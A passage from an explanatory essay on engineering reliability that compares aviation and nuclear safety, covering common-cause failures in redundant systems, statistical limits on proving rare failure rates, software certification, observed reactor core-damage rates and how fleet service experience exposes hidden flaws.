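The FAA lists redundancy among eleven techniques for making an aircraft tolerate failures, and warns that one technique is seldom enough. Three of the other techniques deal with different kinds of common-cause failure.

| Technique | What engineers do | What it protects against | What can still defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity | Use elements that work differently or come from different designs | A shared design fault or software error | Conditions that no design allowed for |
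| Separation | Put distance or strong barriers between elements | A fire, burst or leak in one place | An event larger than the distance between them |
| Isolation | Stop faults from passing through shared pipes, wires or data | Short circuits, leaks and false signals | A connection that nobody noticed or that someone opened |

The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in June 1996, had redundancy without diversity because its two guidance computers ran the same software. Both received a number too large for the software to handle and shut down, and the rocket broke up about 39 seconds into its flight.

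Aircraft designers can get some diversity by measuring one thing in several ways, such as altitude by air pressure, radar and satellite. According to Downer, experiments show that diverse elements are safer together than identical ones, but less safe than the formula for independent elements predicts. Designers with similar training tend to make similar mistakes and to consider the same conditions unusual, so two very different engines may both be too weak to withstand hitting a bird as large as a swan.

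In August 2001, an Airbus A330 crossing the Atlantic had two working engines that shared a fuel supply. Fuel leaked out near the right engine until neither engine had any left, and the crew had to glide to the Azores. If they had isolated the leak in time, one engine would have kept running.

### Ash, shrapnel and birds

On 24 June 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 flew into volcanic ash at 37,000 feet over the Indian Ocean. All four engines stopped within minutes. The aircraft was 180 nautical miles from a usable runway. It glided down out of the ash cloud, and the crew then restarted the engines and landed safely in Jakarta.

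A 747 can fly on fewer than four engines, and airlines had considered losing all four so unlikely that they taught pilots to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault. The extra engines gave no protection against volcanic ash, because all four took in the same air. Engine makers could not easily make engines immune to ash, so aviation authorities set up a network of centres that track ash clouds and warn airlines to avoid them.

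Seven years later, the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 burst in flight. The two remaining engines provided enough thrust, but fragments cut the lines of all three hydraulic systems, which the pilots needed to move the control surfaces. The crew steered by varying the power of the remaining engines and reached the airport at Sioux City, Iowa. Of the 296 people on board, 112 died.

The hydraulic systems had redundancy and some diversity, with separate fluid reservoirs and several pumps whose power sources differed in design, but their lines ran close together in the tail. The manufacturer later added a device to shut off one system's fluid if its lines broke there, so that the aircraft would keep some control.

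Engineers had dismissed this failure before the Sioux City accident. Downer quotes the argument that any "knowledgeable, experienced person" would conclude that it would not happen. The FAA still uses almost the same words in its exception to the ban on catastrophic single failures. The exception is hard to avoid because engineers cannot guard against every imaginable failure, but the accident is a good reason to use it sparingly.

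Birds are a more ordinary common cause. Engine makers test engines by firing birds into them, but a flock can hit both engines at once. Designers cannot put an airliner's engines far enough apart to rule this out. On 15 January 2009 an Airbus A320 climbing out of New York flew into a flock of Canada geese and lost almost all thrust from both engines. The pilots landed on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived.

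### Two engines over an ocean

From 1953, US rules generally required twin-engine airliners to stay within an hour of an airport, measured at their speed on one engine. The rule dated from the piston era, when engines failed often. Jet engines were much more reliable, and by the 1980s manufacturers wanted to sell twin-engine aircraft for ocean routes. The FAA allowed suitable aircraft to fly up to 120 minutes from an airport in 1985, and 180 minutes in 1988.

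Approval depended on how often engines of that type shut down in service. The usual limits across the world fleet were about 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours for 120-minute approval and 0.02 for 180-minute approval. The airline also had to show that it could maintain and operate the aircraft to the required standard.

At 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours, a twin-engine airliner has about a 4 × 10⁻⁴ chance of losing an engine on a ten-hour flight. The chance that the other engine then fails independently during a three-hour diversion is 6 × 10⁻⁵, so the chance of losing both is 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ per flight. If 1% of shutdowns had a cause that also stopped the other engine, the chance of losing both would be about 4 × 10⁻⁶, more than 150 times higher.

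Airlines therefore have to prevent mistakes that affect both engines, as well as keep the shutdown rate low. In 1983 mechanics serviced all three engines of a Lockheed L-1011 without fitting the oil seals, and all three lost oil in flight. According to Downer, the precaution for twin-engine ocean flights is to have different people do the same job on each engine. Airlines whose shutdown rate exceeds the limit must also look for common causes and report their findings to the FAA.

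The evidence from service is useful because there is so much of it. Large jets, most of them with two engines, logged roughly 150 million engine hours in 2025. Even at a tenth of the shutdown rate allowed for 180-minute approval, they would have had about 300 shutdowns. If 1% of those had affected both engines, there would have been about three double failures that year, and regulators would soon have noticed.

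The FAA does not always wait for this experience. In 1995 it approved the new Boeing 777 for 180 minutes before the aircraft had carried any passengers, based on long engine tests and a special flight programme. Airlines then reported every engine shutdown, so regulators could withdraw the approval if the engines did worse than expected.

Boeing argued that the 777 was safer with two engines than it would have been with four, because each additional engine is another that might explode. Downer illustrates this with an imaginary aircraft whose engines are deliberately unreliable. Each engine has a one-in-ten chance of failing on a flight, a tenth of failures are explosions that destroy the aircraft, and one working engine is enough to fly. The two-engine version is lost on 2.8% of flights and the four-engine version on 3.9%, because the added risk of an explosion outweighs the reduced risk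 of losing every engine.

### The Browns Ferry fire

On 22 March 1975, workers at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama were resealing a hole where electrical cables entered the Unit 1 reactor building, after opening it to add more cables. The NRC's *Cable Fire at Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant* (1975) explains that the plant kept the air pressure slightly higher on one side of the wall, so any gap would produce a draught. A worker used a candle to check for draughts, and the flame set fire to the temporary polyurethane seal.

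The cables burned for about seven and a half hours. According to the NRC's *Before the Browns Ferry Fire* (2013), the fire disabled all of Unit 1's emergency core cooling systems and many of Unit 2's. The plant had redundant pumps and valves in different places, but their power and control cables ran close together. Nuclear Engineering International reports that circuits for both safety trains failed and that control room lights gave false indications.

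The operators improvised by lowering the pressure in the Unit 1 reactor until a condensate booster pump, part of the ordinary steam circuit, could push water into it. The water level fell from about five metres above the fuel to little more than one metre, but the fuel stayed covered. The fire went out after workers switched from portable carbon dioxide extinguishers to water hoses.

In 1980 the NRC adopted fire rules meant to stop a single fire from doing as much damage as the one at Browns Ferry, where separating the redundant equipment would have helped more than adding another pump. Where cables for redundant equipment share an area, plants can protect one set with a barrier that resists fire for three hours, or keep the sets at least 20 feet (six metres) apart, with nothing flammable between them and with fire detectors and automatic suppression. Other options include a separate way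 of shutting down the reactor.

### The flooded generators at Fukushima

The Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan had six reactors and 13 emergency diesel generators. Three reactors were running on 11 March 2011 when a magnitude 9 earthquake cut the plant off from the grid. The reactors shut down and the available generators started as intended.

Less than an hour later, a tsunami flooded the site to about 14 or 15 metres above sea level. The ground around Units 1 to 4 was at 10 metres, and the plant's owner, TEPCO, had designed its defences for a tsunami of about 6 metres. The water flooded the generators, many of which were in basements, or wrecked the shoreline pumps that supplied their cooling water.

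Two air-cooled generators for Units 2 and 4 stood at ground level in another building. They survived the flood but could not supply power because the water had reached the switchgear that connected them to the plant. TEPCO had diverse generators and had separated some of them, but the switchgear was still exposed to the same water. The only generator on the site that kept supplying power was an air-cooled one on higher ground at Unit 6, and workers used it to save both Unit 5 and Unit 6.

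Batteries were the next layer of defence, but the flood disabled most of them at Units 1 and 2. *Fire When Not Ready*, an article from the Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group, notes that the design gave workers up to eight hours to restore power, but they needed nine days. The cores of Units 1, 2 and 3 melted.

TEPCO had identified the hazard that made the generators fail together, but had not yet acted on it. In 2008 its engineers calculated that a tsunami could reach more than 15 metres at the site. The company considered the estimate too uncertain and ordered more study before building new defences.

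### Hazards at a fixed site

A flood affects a whole site at once, including the grid connection, the backup generators and the roads that repair crews would use. In the earlier example of a plant that loses grid power, the accident sequence had a frequency of about 3 × 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year. If a flood cuts off the grid, disables both generators and keeps workers from restoring power once in 10,000 years, the flood alone contributes 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. That is about thirty times as much as the original sequence and equal to the NRC's entire benchmark for core damage. Adding more generators in the same basement would not lower that figure, because the flood would disable them too.

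Aircraft also encounter dangerous weather, volcanic ash and birds, but usually for minutes, and their crews can often fly around them. A reactor stays in one place for decades and needs cooling even after it shuts down, because its fuel still produces decay heat. An external hazard that could disable several safety systems at once is therefore a greater concern for a nuclear plant than for an aircraft.

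Inside the plant, reactor designers can separate redundant systems with concrete walls and hundreds of metres of distance, while aircraft designers have to fit every system into a light structure a few metres wide. The European Pressurised Reactor, a French and German design, has four safety trains in four separate buildings, some on opposite sides of the reactor. A fire would have difficulty reaching all four buildings, whereas an engine fragment could cross an entire aircraft. After Fukushima, the NRC required US plants to keep portable pumps and generators in protected places, with more available from regional centres.

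Another approach is to rely on less equipment. Passive cooling uses natural forces to carry heat away from the reactor core. Water runs down from a raised tank, or hot water rises from the core, gives up its heat and sinks back. Westinghouse designed its AP1000 reactor to cool itself this way for 72 hours after an accident, without operator action or power from the grid or diesel generators. A flood that destroys the diesel generators is much less dangerous if the reactor can be cooled without them.

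Passive cooling removes the dependence on generators, but designers still have to find the other common causes that could make it fail. Most passive systems still need valves to open, and the forces that move the water are weak, so debris or trapped gas can slow the flow. Fukushima's Unit 1 had a passive system called an isolation condenser, in which steam condensed in a cooled tank and the water ran back down to the reactor. Shortly before the tsunami arrived, operators had closed a valve to keep the reactor from cooling too quickly. When the batteries failed, the operators could not see the valves' positions or control them reliably. Later designs make greater use of valves that move to their safe position when power fails.

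### Can engineers establish independence?

Downer agrees that redundancy makes machines safer but objects to using the calculation as proof. To learn how often two elements fail together, engineers would have to test them as a pair, and that test would take as long as the one they were trying to avoid. Diversity does not solve this, because nobody can measure exactly how different two designs are. Even physical separation is open to interpretation. When Boeing sought approval for the 747-400, US and European regulators disagreed about the meaning of the same wording on separating redundant wires, and Boeing had to redesign the wiring late in the process.

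Redundancy also adds complexity. The device that detects a failure and switches to the backup can itself fail, and a person doing the same job can make a mistake. After an engine failed on a British Midland Boeing 737 in January 1989, the pilots shut down the healthy one, and the aircraft crashed near Kegworth in England. In *The Aviation Paradox*, Downer applies the criticism to both reactors and jetliners, because regulators of both combine test results with redundancy calculations.

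Nuclear engineers reply that they stopped assuming decades ago that redundant components fail independently. Their risk assessments include common-cause failures, with probabilities drawn from operating records. NRC guidance tells analysts to look for groups of components with similar purposes, manufacturers, maintenance or surroundings, because these are the most likely to fail together. Bäckström and colleagues argue for giving redundancy partial credit, because full credit hides real risks and no credit leaves a plant's owner unable to tell which improvements are worth the money.

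*Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the figures the NRC uses. Its alpha factors are a more detailed version of β that distinguishes two components failing together from three or more. For pairs of motor-driven pumps that should start on demand, about 1.1% of failure events involve both pumps, which corresponds to a β of about 2%. For failures with environmental causes, such as debris, heat or smoke, β is nearly 7%. The 5% in the generator example is therefore a realistic order of magnitude.

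The same records suggest that plants have become better at preventing these failures. US plants had 32.8 common-cause events a year in 1997–2001 and 3.3 a year in 2017–2020. Complete common-cause failures fell from 5.0 a year to 0.5. The number of US reactors fell only slightly in that time, so it can't explain most of the improvement. But the estimates are getting harder to make because there were only 13 events in 2017–2020, and Ma and colleagues say that analysts may need a new method.

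For pumps, valves and generators, this is a good answer to Downer. Engineers do not have to prove perfect independence if they can measure how far the equipment falls short of it. The answer is much weaker for rare events that affect a whole site. The NRC's database records failures one reactor at a time, and Idaho National Laboratory still plans to study failures shared between reactors. The database's environmental category excludes earthquake vibration. Analysts model earthquakes and floods separately, using estimates of how often they occur and what they would damage.

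Assessing the risk at Fukushima depended on estimating the height of the largest plausible tsunami, and the plant's operating history contained no evidence about that. Records of how reliably diesel generators start would have been little help, because the generators did start. Downer's criticism applies most strongly to estimates like the one for the tsunami. He adds that aviation regulators rely less on redundancy calculations than their rules suggest, because they can consult the service records of earlier, similar aircraft.

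## What tests and calculations can show before a design enters service

Regulators of aircraft and reactors have to judge how often a new design will fail catastrophically before anyone has operated it. Downer contrasts this with the case of a rifle, whose reliability an army can measure by counting how often it jams when soldiers use it. Testing a new design helps, but simple statistics show that it can prove little about very rare failures.

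### The rule of three

Suppose a machine fails at random, at a constant rate of λ failures per hour. The probability that it runs for *n* hours without failing is:

P(no failures) = e^(−λ*n*)

A fairly unreliable machine can pass a test by luck. To allow for this, engineers find the failure rate at which a machine would pass only 5% of the time:

e^(−λ*n*) = 0.05

λ*n* = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3

λ ≈ 3/*n*

After *n* hours without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n* per hour. This rule of three applies equally to flights, test starts and reactor-years.

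If test pilots fly a new airliner for 5,000 hours without a catastrophic failure, the upper limit on the rate of such failures is 6 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. That is 600,000 times the rate the FAA allows for a catastrophic failure condition. The table shows how much failure-free operation engineers would need to confirm the usual targets by experience alone. It uses the 78.3 million hours that large jets flew in 2025 and the 415 reactors that GRS, a German nuclear safety organisation, lists as operating worldwide.

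| Target | Failure-free operation needed | Time for the whole world fleet |
|---|---|---|
| One catastrophic failure condition, 10⁻⁹ per flight hour | 3 billion flight hours | 38 years |
| Core damage, 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year | 30,000 reactor-years | 72 years |
| Large release, 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year | 3 million reactor-years | 7,200 years |

A single failure during the test raises the upper limit to about 4.7/*n*, so engineers would need over 50% more operation to support the same claim. The rule also assumes that test conditions match those in service.

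### Testing software

For hardware, engineers can partly avoid this problem by testing components separately and combining the results, with an allowance for causes that could make several components fail together. Software is harder to assess because it doesn't wear out. It fails when an input exposes a design mistake, and every copy contains the same mistake. The inputs arrive unpredictably, so the failures still look random and have a rate that engineers could in principle measure.

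NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), calculated how long it would take to test software for extreme reliability. Their target was one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, or an average of ten billion hours between failures. Testers running one copy of the software would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see it fail once. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years.

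Testers normally fix bugs as they find them, so Butler and Finelli also tried projecting how much these fixes would improve reliability. In an earlier experiment, one program failed on 98% of inputs after programmers had removed one bug, and on less than 0.1% after they had removed six. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target once programmers had removed 23 bugs. But the last of these would cause failures so rarely that testers would need about 340,000 years to find it. For the six programs in the experiment, this estimate ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

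Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that debugging slows down like this because testers tend to find the most troublesome bugs first, so the ones that remain cause failures less and less often. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

Littlewood and Strigini also argued that a person with no prior opinion of a piece of software, after watching it run for some time without failing, should give it an even chance of running that long again without failure. To give it an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, the person would already need to have seen a billion. A developer's good track record provides only limited further assurance. If a company's last ten projects all met their reliability targets, similar reasoning leaves a one-in-twelve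 chance that the next will miss.

Some nuclear software is easier to test than flight software. A flight-control computer processes ten or more sets of inputs every second, but a reactor's emergency shutdown system rarely has to act, so testers can simulate many years of demands on it fairly quickly. They need about 30,000 trials without a failure to show that the system fails no more than once in 10,000 demands.

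British nuclear guidelines in the early 1990s did not allow claims of a failure probability below one in 10,000 for safety-critical software. Designers who needed greater reliability had to add a separate protection system. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, note that the requirement for the whole protection system has since tightened, from one failure in ten million demands at the Sizewell B plant to one in a billion for the European Pressurised Reactor proposed in Britain. They agree that faster computers allow longer simulated tests. However, testers must then consider whether their equipment recognises every wrong answer, and running more tests on the same equipment does not show whether it does.

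### Approving software without a failure rate

The main avionics software standard, DO-178, sets no failure probability. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the standard's explanation that prediction methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". The current version, DO-178C, instead sets out a development process with five levels, assigned according to the worst failure condition the software could cause.

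| Level | Worst failure condition | Objectives to meet | What tests of the code must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every condition in every decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set coverage |
| E | No safety effect | None | No set coverage |

The objectives include tracing every requirement to the code that carries it out and to the tests that check it. At the higher levels, someone other than the author has to do more of the checking. At level A, testers have to show that each condition in a decision affects the result by itself. For example, if a program may open a thrust reverser only when the aircraft is on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever, they check that the reverser opens when both conditions are true and stays shut when either one is false.

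Littlewood and Strigini objected in 1993 that regulators required a very low failure probability, admitted that nobody could prove it, and then accepted something weaker. In 2011 they suggested a more favourable interpretation, that careful development is evidence that the software may contain no dangerous faults at all, rather than evidence that it fails at a particular low rate. But they said the industry had collected little hard evidence of how well the recommended practices work.

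Tests and calculations done before a design enters service can miss a rare fault. In October 2008 an Airbus A330, Qantas Flight 72, pitched sharply down twice over the Indian Ocean, injuring more than 100 people. Its flight-control computers had mishandled a particular pattern of false data from a sensor unit. Australian investigators found no other case in 28 million flight hours on A330s and similar A340s. Testing was very unlikely to reveal a fault that rare.

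DO-178 also gives little protection against a bad specification. The MCAS software on the 737 MAX worked as Boeing had specified. Developers base the software level on the failure-condition class, so an error like Boeing's "major" classification can even lower the standard the software has to meet.

Machine-learned components fit this process poorly because developers cannot trace the numbers inside a trained network to individual requirements. The FAA's 2024 roadmap separates systems that finish learning before they enter service from those that continue to learn in use. In guidance published the same year, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks developers to define the conditions in which a component will operate and show that its training data represent them. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA is now moving toward domain-specific requirements.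 *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the two agencies also plan regular leadership reviews of certification pathways and flight-deck automation. By the rule of three, a million independent test images without an error show that the error rate is below about three in a million, but only for images like those in the test.

### Downer's paradox

Downer extends these doubts from software to whole machines, most fully in *Rational Accidents* (2024). He argues that nobody should be able to predict an airliner's reliability as well as regulators apparently do.

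A test never reproduces real service exactly, so engineers have to judge which differences matter. Engine makers fire freshly killed birds into engines because thawed birds have lost moisture, but specialists still disagree about the right species, number and speed. The British maker of the Comet, the first jet airliner, put a test cabin through some 16,000 pressure cycles, yet two Comets broke up in 1954 after about 1,300 and 900 flights. Engineers had earlier used the test cabin for a strength test at much higher pressure, which had made its metal more resistant to cracking than that of the Comets in service.

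The historians of technology Walter Vincenti and Edward Constant think this kind of doubt matters little in practice. Engineers want things that work, and as Constant puts it, "most of our stuff works most of the time". Engineers also leave margins for what they don't know. A wing that holds 1.5 times its greatest expected load will probably survive a gust that nobody modelled correctly.

Downer replies that extreme reliability leaves almost no room for mistakes. A calculation supports him. Suppose engineers are 99% sure that a system fails once in a billion hours, but there is a 1% chance that they have missed something and it really fails once in 100,000 hours. Their overall estimate should be about one failure in 10 million hours, a hundred times the intended rate. Almost all of the estimated risk comes from the possibility that the analysis is wrong.

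Downer's point is much stronger against a claim of one meltdown in two million reactor-years than against a claim of one in 10,000. If engineers are 99% sure that a reactor meets the 10⁻⁴ benchmark for core damage, a 1% chance that the true rate is ten times higher raises their estimate by only about 9%. Safety margins can also make an analysis overestimate the risk.

He concludes from this that the predictions should fail, and that the machines should be less reliable than predicted, because engineers cannot remove a weakness they have not found. The first conclusion follows more easily than the second, because a machine can be extremely reliable even if nobody can prove it, and some protections work against failures that nobody foresaw. At Three Mile Island, the containment building held most of the radioactive material even though the operators had misunderstood the accident.

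Yet airliners perform about as well as regulators predict, which Downer calls the aviation paradox. The evidence is good for aircraft as a whole but weaker for the predicted rates of individual failures. If an aircraft type has flown 100 million hours without a particular failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour on the rate of that failure, which is thirty times the FAA's limit. The prediction was also clearly wrong for the 737 MAX.

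Downer's exception is Concorde, which had unusual wings, materials, speed and cruising altitude. It made about 50,000 flights and had one fatal crash, in July 2000, a rate of 20 per million flights. That is more than a hundred times the rate for airlines in 2021–2025, and Downer concludes that regulators had misjudged its safety. But one crash is weak evidence, since the 95% confidence range for Concorde's rate runs from about 0.5 to 111 crashes per million flights, which includes the rates of many ordinary jets from its early years.

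Downer resolves the paradox by arguing that regulators really judge a new airliner by the service record of earlier, similar ones. Reactor regulators have much less of that experience. Downer and Ramana (2020), in *Empires built on sand*, add that people trust engineers largely because they can see that bridges stand and telephones connect. Nobody can check a claim of one meltdown in a million years this way, so Downer and Ramana argue that it does not deserve the same trust.

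### Predicted and observed core damage

Early estimates of reactor risk relied heavily on multiplying the failure probabilities of separate subsystems. In 1966, General Electric put the chance of a catastrophic failure at one in a million per year. According to Raju (2014), *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, the company reasoned that three major subsystems would all have to fail, and that each would fail once in a hundred years. Multiplying those probabilities is correct only if the subsystems fail independently.

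The *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 was far more thorough. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led a team that analysed two US plants with event trees and fault trees. They estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. After a critical review, the NRC announced shortly before the accident at Three Mile Island that it "does not regard as reliable" the study's figures for overall risk.

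The study was more successful at finding weaknesses. It concluded that small leaks and operators' mistakes contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks that had dominated earlier safety work. The Three Mile Island accident involved both a small leak and operators' mistakes. This is a good reason to do such assessments even if the final number is unreliable, because a plant's owner can fix a weakness without knowing its exact probability.

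Designers of newer reactors have calculated much lower figures. Raju, a physicist, lists three:

- Areva's European Pressurised Reactor, one case of core damage in 1.4 million reactor-years
- Westinghouse's AP1000, one in 2 million
- the Russian-designed reactors at Kudankulam in India, one in 10 million

He finds eight core-damage accidents in the 15,247 reactor-years that commercial plants had accumulated by the end of 2012. Five were at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three reactors at Fukushima. The other three were two at Saint-Laurent in France, in 1969 and 1980, which melted small amounts of fuel, and one at Greifswald in East Germany in 1989.

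Adding almost 14 more years of operation by 415 reactors brings the total to roughly 21,000 reactor-years. Perhaps 16,000 of these come from light-water reactors, the most common type, which use ordinary water to cool the core and slow the neutrons. No commercial reactor has melted down since Fukushima. The table uses these approximate totals and counts the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima as "severe".

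| What counts | Accidents | Observed rate, one in | 95% range, one in |
|---|---|---|---|
| All core damage, Fukushima as three | 8 | 2,600 reactor-years | 1,300 to 6,100 |
| All core damage, Fukushima as one | 6 | 3,500 | 1,600 to 9,500 |
| Severe only, Fukushima as three | 5 | 4,200 | 1,800 to 13,000 |
| Severe only, Fukushima as one | 3 | 7,000 | 2,400 to 34,000 |
| Severe, light-water only, Fukushima as three | 4 | 4,000 | 1,600 to 15,000 |
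| Severe, light-water only, Fukushima as one | 2 | 8,000 | 2,200 to 66,000 |

The answer changes by a factor of three depending on what is counted. Raju counts the Fukushima reactors separately because each one also adds to the total of reactor-years. That is the right way to estimate the chance that any given reactor will melt down, but counting Fukushima once makes more sense for estimating how often the world will have a nuclear disaster. The confidence ranges assume that accidents are independent, so they are too narrow in the rows that count Fukushima three times.

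Every observed rate is higher than the NRC's benchmark of one in 10,000. However, all four ranges for severe accidents include the benchmark, so reactors may have met it. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) similarly compares three to five core-damage events with the roughly one that the benchmark implied.

The fairest test of the *Reactor Safety Study* uses light-water reactors, the type it analysed. Its estimate of one meltdown in 20,000 reactor-years implies 0.8 severe accidents in these reactors so far. They have had two if Fukushima counts as one accident, and if the estimate were right, there would be about a 19% chance of two or more. If Fukushima counts as three, they have had four, and the chance of at least that many falls to about 1%. The estimate was probably too low, but the strength of the evidence against it depends largely on how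 one counts the meltdowns caused by a single tsunami.

The estimates for new designs are much further from the record. The observed rates are about 250 to 750 times Westinghouse's figure for the AP1000. Raju calculates that if the true rate had been 10⁻⁷ or lower, this many accidents would have been almost impossible, and he says this holds even if safety has improved exponentially. This is strong evidence that reactors in general have never been that safe. It is weaker evidence about the AP1000, since Westinghouse never claimed that its figure applied to the reactors at Chernobyl or Fukushima.

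Most other statistical studies agree with Raju that probabilistic assessments underestimate the risk. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), which draws on a much larger set of incidents and accidents than Raju's, reports that almost all of these studies found the underestimate to be large.

Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021) argue in *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* that the calculation cannot properly represent a link between the event that starts an accident and the equipment that should stop it. At Fukushima, the earthquake cut off outside power, which made the backup generators necessary, and also caused the tsunami that disabled nearly all of them. Analysts do include such links for the earthquakes, fires and floods they think of, so the error should come mainly from links they have missed or judged too unlikely.

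### Do accidents in old reactors count?

The nuclear industry replies that these accidents happened in reactors unlike the ones it wants to build. Chernobyl's chain reaction could speed up when its cooling water boiled, and the reactor had no Western-style containment building. The Saint-Laurent reactors were gas-cooled and closed decades ago. Downer's *Disowning Fukushima* describes how experts also treated the 2011 accident as largely irrelevant to other plants.

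He answers that if an accident in an old reactor is not evidence about a new one, then the industry cannot use the old reactors' years without accidents as evidence that a new one is safe.

Six AP1000 reactors operate in China and the United States, and by late 2026 they had run for about 40 reactor-years without core damage. By the rule of three, that record shows only that the core damage rate is below about 7.5% per reactor-year. That limit is about 150,000 times Westinghouse's estimate, so almost all the confidence in the design has to come from evidence other than its operating record.

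Both sides can use part of the older record. Pumps, valves and diesel generators work in much the same way in many plants, so their failure rates are relevant to a new reactor that uses them. Chernobyl's unstable chain reaction is much less relevant to a design whose reaction slows when its water boils. But engineers can only correct for causes they know about. Past accidents also show how often a fleet can meet a hazard that its designers underestimated, and changing the reactor doesn't remove that risk.

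The years since Fukushima are encouraging but do not settle the question. Reactors have run for about 6,500 reactor-years without another meltdown, which gives an upper limit on the meltdown rate of one per 2,200 reactor-years. That limit is higher than any of the historical averages in the table.

### Testing a full-size reactor

Devanney would avoid much of this argument by testing full-size prototypes. Under his proposal, a developer would have to show that a reactor survives both a loss of coolant and a complete loss of power in which the control rods fail to shut it down. Engineers would also shake a prototype to find the strongest earthquake it can withstand. Developers would pay for the tests at a shared site, and the regulator could not later apply tougher criteria to a design that had passed.

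A full-size test can reveal an error that calculations missed, as the A380 wing test did in 2006. With fixed criteria, investors would also know in advance what a design has to achieve. But aircraft makers rely on full-size tests for only part of certification, and on analysis and judgement for the rest.

One successful test also provides almost no information about how often a system will fail. If a cooling system has worked in a single trial, the 95% upper confidence limit on its probability of failure is still 95%. After ten successes in ten trials, it is about 26%. The test is useful mainly because small changes in conditions tend to produce small changes in how a physical system behaves. If the measured temperatures match the calculated ones, engineers have some reason to trust the same calculation under slightly different conditions. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this reasoning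 fails for software, where a tiny change in input can produce a completely different result.

Engineers have already carried out several tests of this kind on real reactors.

| Reactor | What the operators did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Loss-of-Fluid Test facility, Idaho, about 50 megawatts of heat | Simulated large pipe breaks and other losses of cooling in 1978–1985 | The fuel stayed much cooler than the legal limit in the first large-break tests. In the last experiment, researchers deliberately let part of the fuel melt. |
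| Experimental Breeder Reactor II, Idaho, about 62 megawatts of heat | Blocked automatic shutdown at full power on 3 April 1986, then stopped the main coolant pumps. Later that day they repeated the exercise by cutting off the system that carried heat away. | The reactor reduced its own power both times, without damage. |
| HTR-PM, Shandong, China, two reactors running at 200 megawatts of heat each | Removed the normal cooling from one reactor in August 2023 and from the other in September | Both cooled down naturally, without emergency cooling systems. |

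The second Idaho reactor used liquid sodium as coolant. When the sodium got hotter, the core and its supports expanded, more neutrons escaped, and the chain reaction slowed. This is close to the blackout test that Devanney wants.

Testing HTR-PM comes closest to a full-size test, because the plant supplies power to the grid. Its fuel is graphite balls containing coated uranium particles that withstand very high temperatures. Its core produces roughly a thirtieth as much heat per cubic metre as a large water-cooled reactor's, so decay heat can escape through the vessel wall before the fuel overheats. Most of today's reactors are too powerful for their size to cool themselves this way, so testing HTR-PM provides little evidence about them. Similar tests would be more practical for small new designs, and a 2026 US rule on data from demonstration reactors may encourage developers to run them.

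The Idaho and Shandong tests leave out most of what made Fukushima dangerous. The three reactors that melted down coped with losing outside power until the tsunami arrived, so they might well have passed a test that only cut off the grid. Whoever sets the pass mark has to decide in advance how bad an accident could be, and Downer says testing always involves this kind of judgement.

Earthquakes are especially difficult to test for. The world's largest shaking table, in Japan, can carry about 1,200 tonnes. That may be enough for a reactor vessel or a small module, but a complete large plant weighs hundreds of times as much. Devanney would allow a tested design at any site where the strongest earthquake on record was within the design's limit. If a site has 400 years of records and no earthquake above that limit, by the rule of three we can be 95% confident only that earthquakes above it happen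 less often than about once in 130 years. The NRC's benchmark for core damage from all causes is once in 10,000 years.

Engineers also test a prototype when it is new and its crew expect the test. A reactor may operate for 60 years or more, while pipes corrode, seals harden, owners replace equipment and experienced staff retire. Engineers can age a cable or a metal sample faster in a laboratory, but they cannot run a whole plant for 60 years before the first customer buys one.

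## How a fleet in service reveals and removes failures

Aircraft makers cannot test a new airliner for its whole life before it enters service either. But airlines soon operate hundreds or thousands of each successful design, so rare faults appear while much of the fleet is still young. Engineers can then fix the other aircraft before the same fault destroys them.

### What the process needs

Downer identifies three conditions for this process. Service experience is the operating time a design has accumulated, along with its record of failures and near misses. Design stability is his term for an industry's reluctance to change a proven design except in small steps. Recursive practice, a term he takes from Edward Constant, means repeatedly investigating failures and using the findings to revise the design.

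Suppose a design has a hidden flaw that destroys an aircraft once in ten million flight hours. By Boeing's figures, the average large jet flew about 2,550 hours in 2025. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 such jets would lose one to the flaw about every four years. A fleet of ten would lose one about every 400 years, so its operators would probably retire the design without learning of the flaw.

An accident helps prevent others only if investigators find the cause and someone fixes it in the rest of the fleet. The fix helps later aircraft only if they resemble the earlier ones. For example, knowing how cracks grow from one kind of rivet hole tells engineers little about a fuselage without rivets.

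According to Downer, experience and stability are enough for regulators to predict a new jet's reliability, but making jets safer also requires recursive practice. Boeing, for example, compiles lessons from jets in service into an internal volume called *Design Objectives and Criteria*, which its engineers use when they plan a new jetliner.

### The Comet, according to the official inquiry

The Comet had very little service experience by April 1954, when the fleet had flown almost 25,000 hours, according to the British court of inquiry's report, *Civil Aircraft Accident* (Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation, 1955). Today's large jets together fly that much in under three hours.

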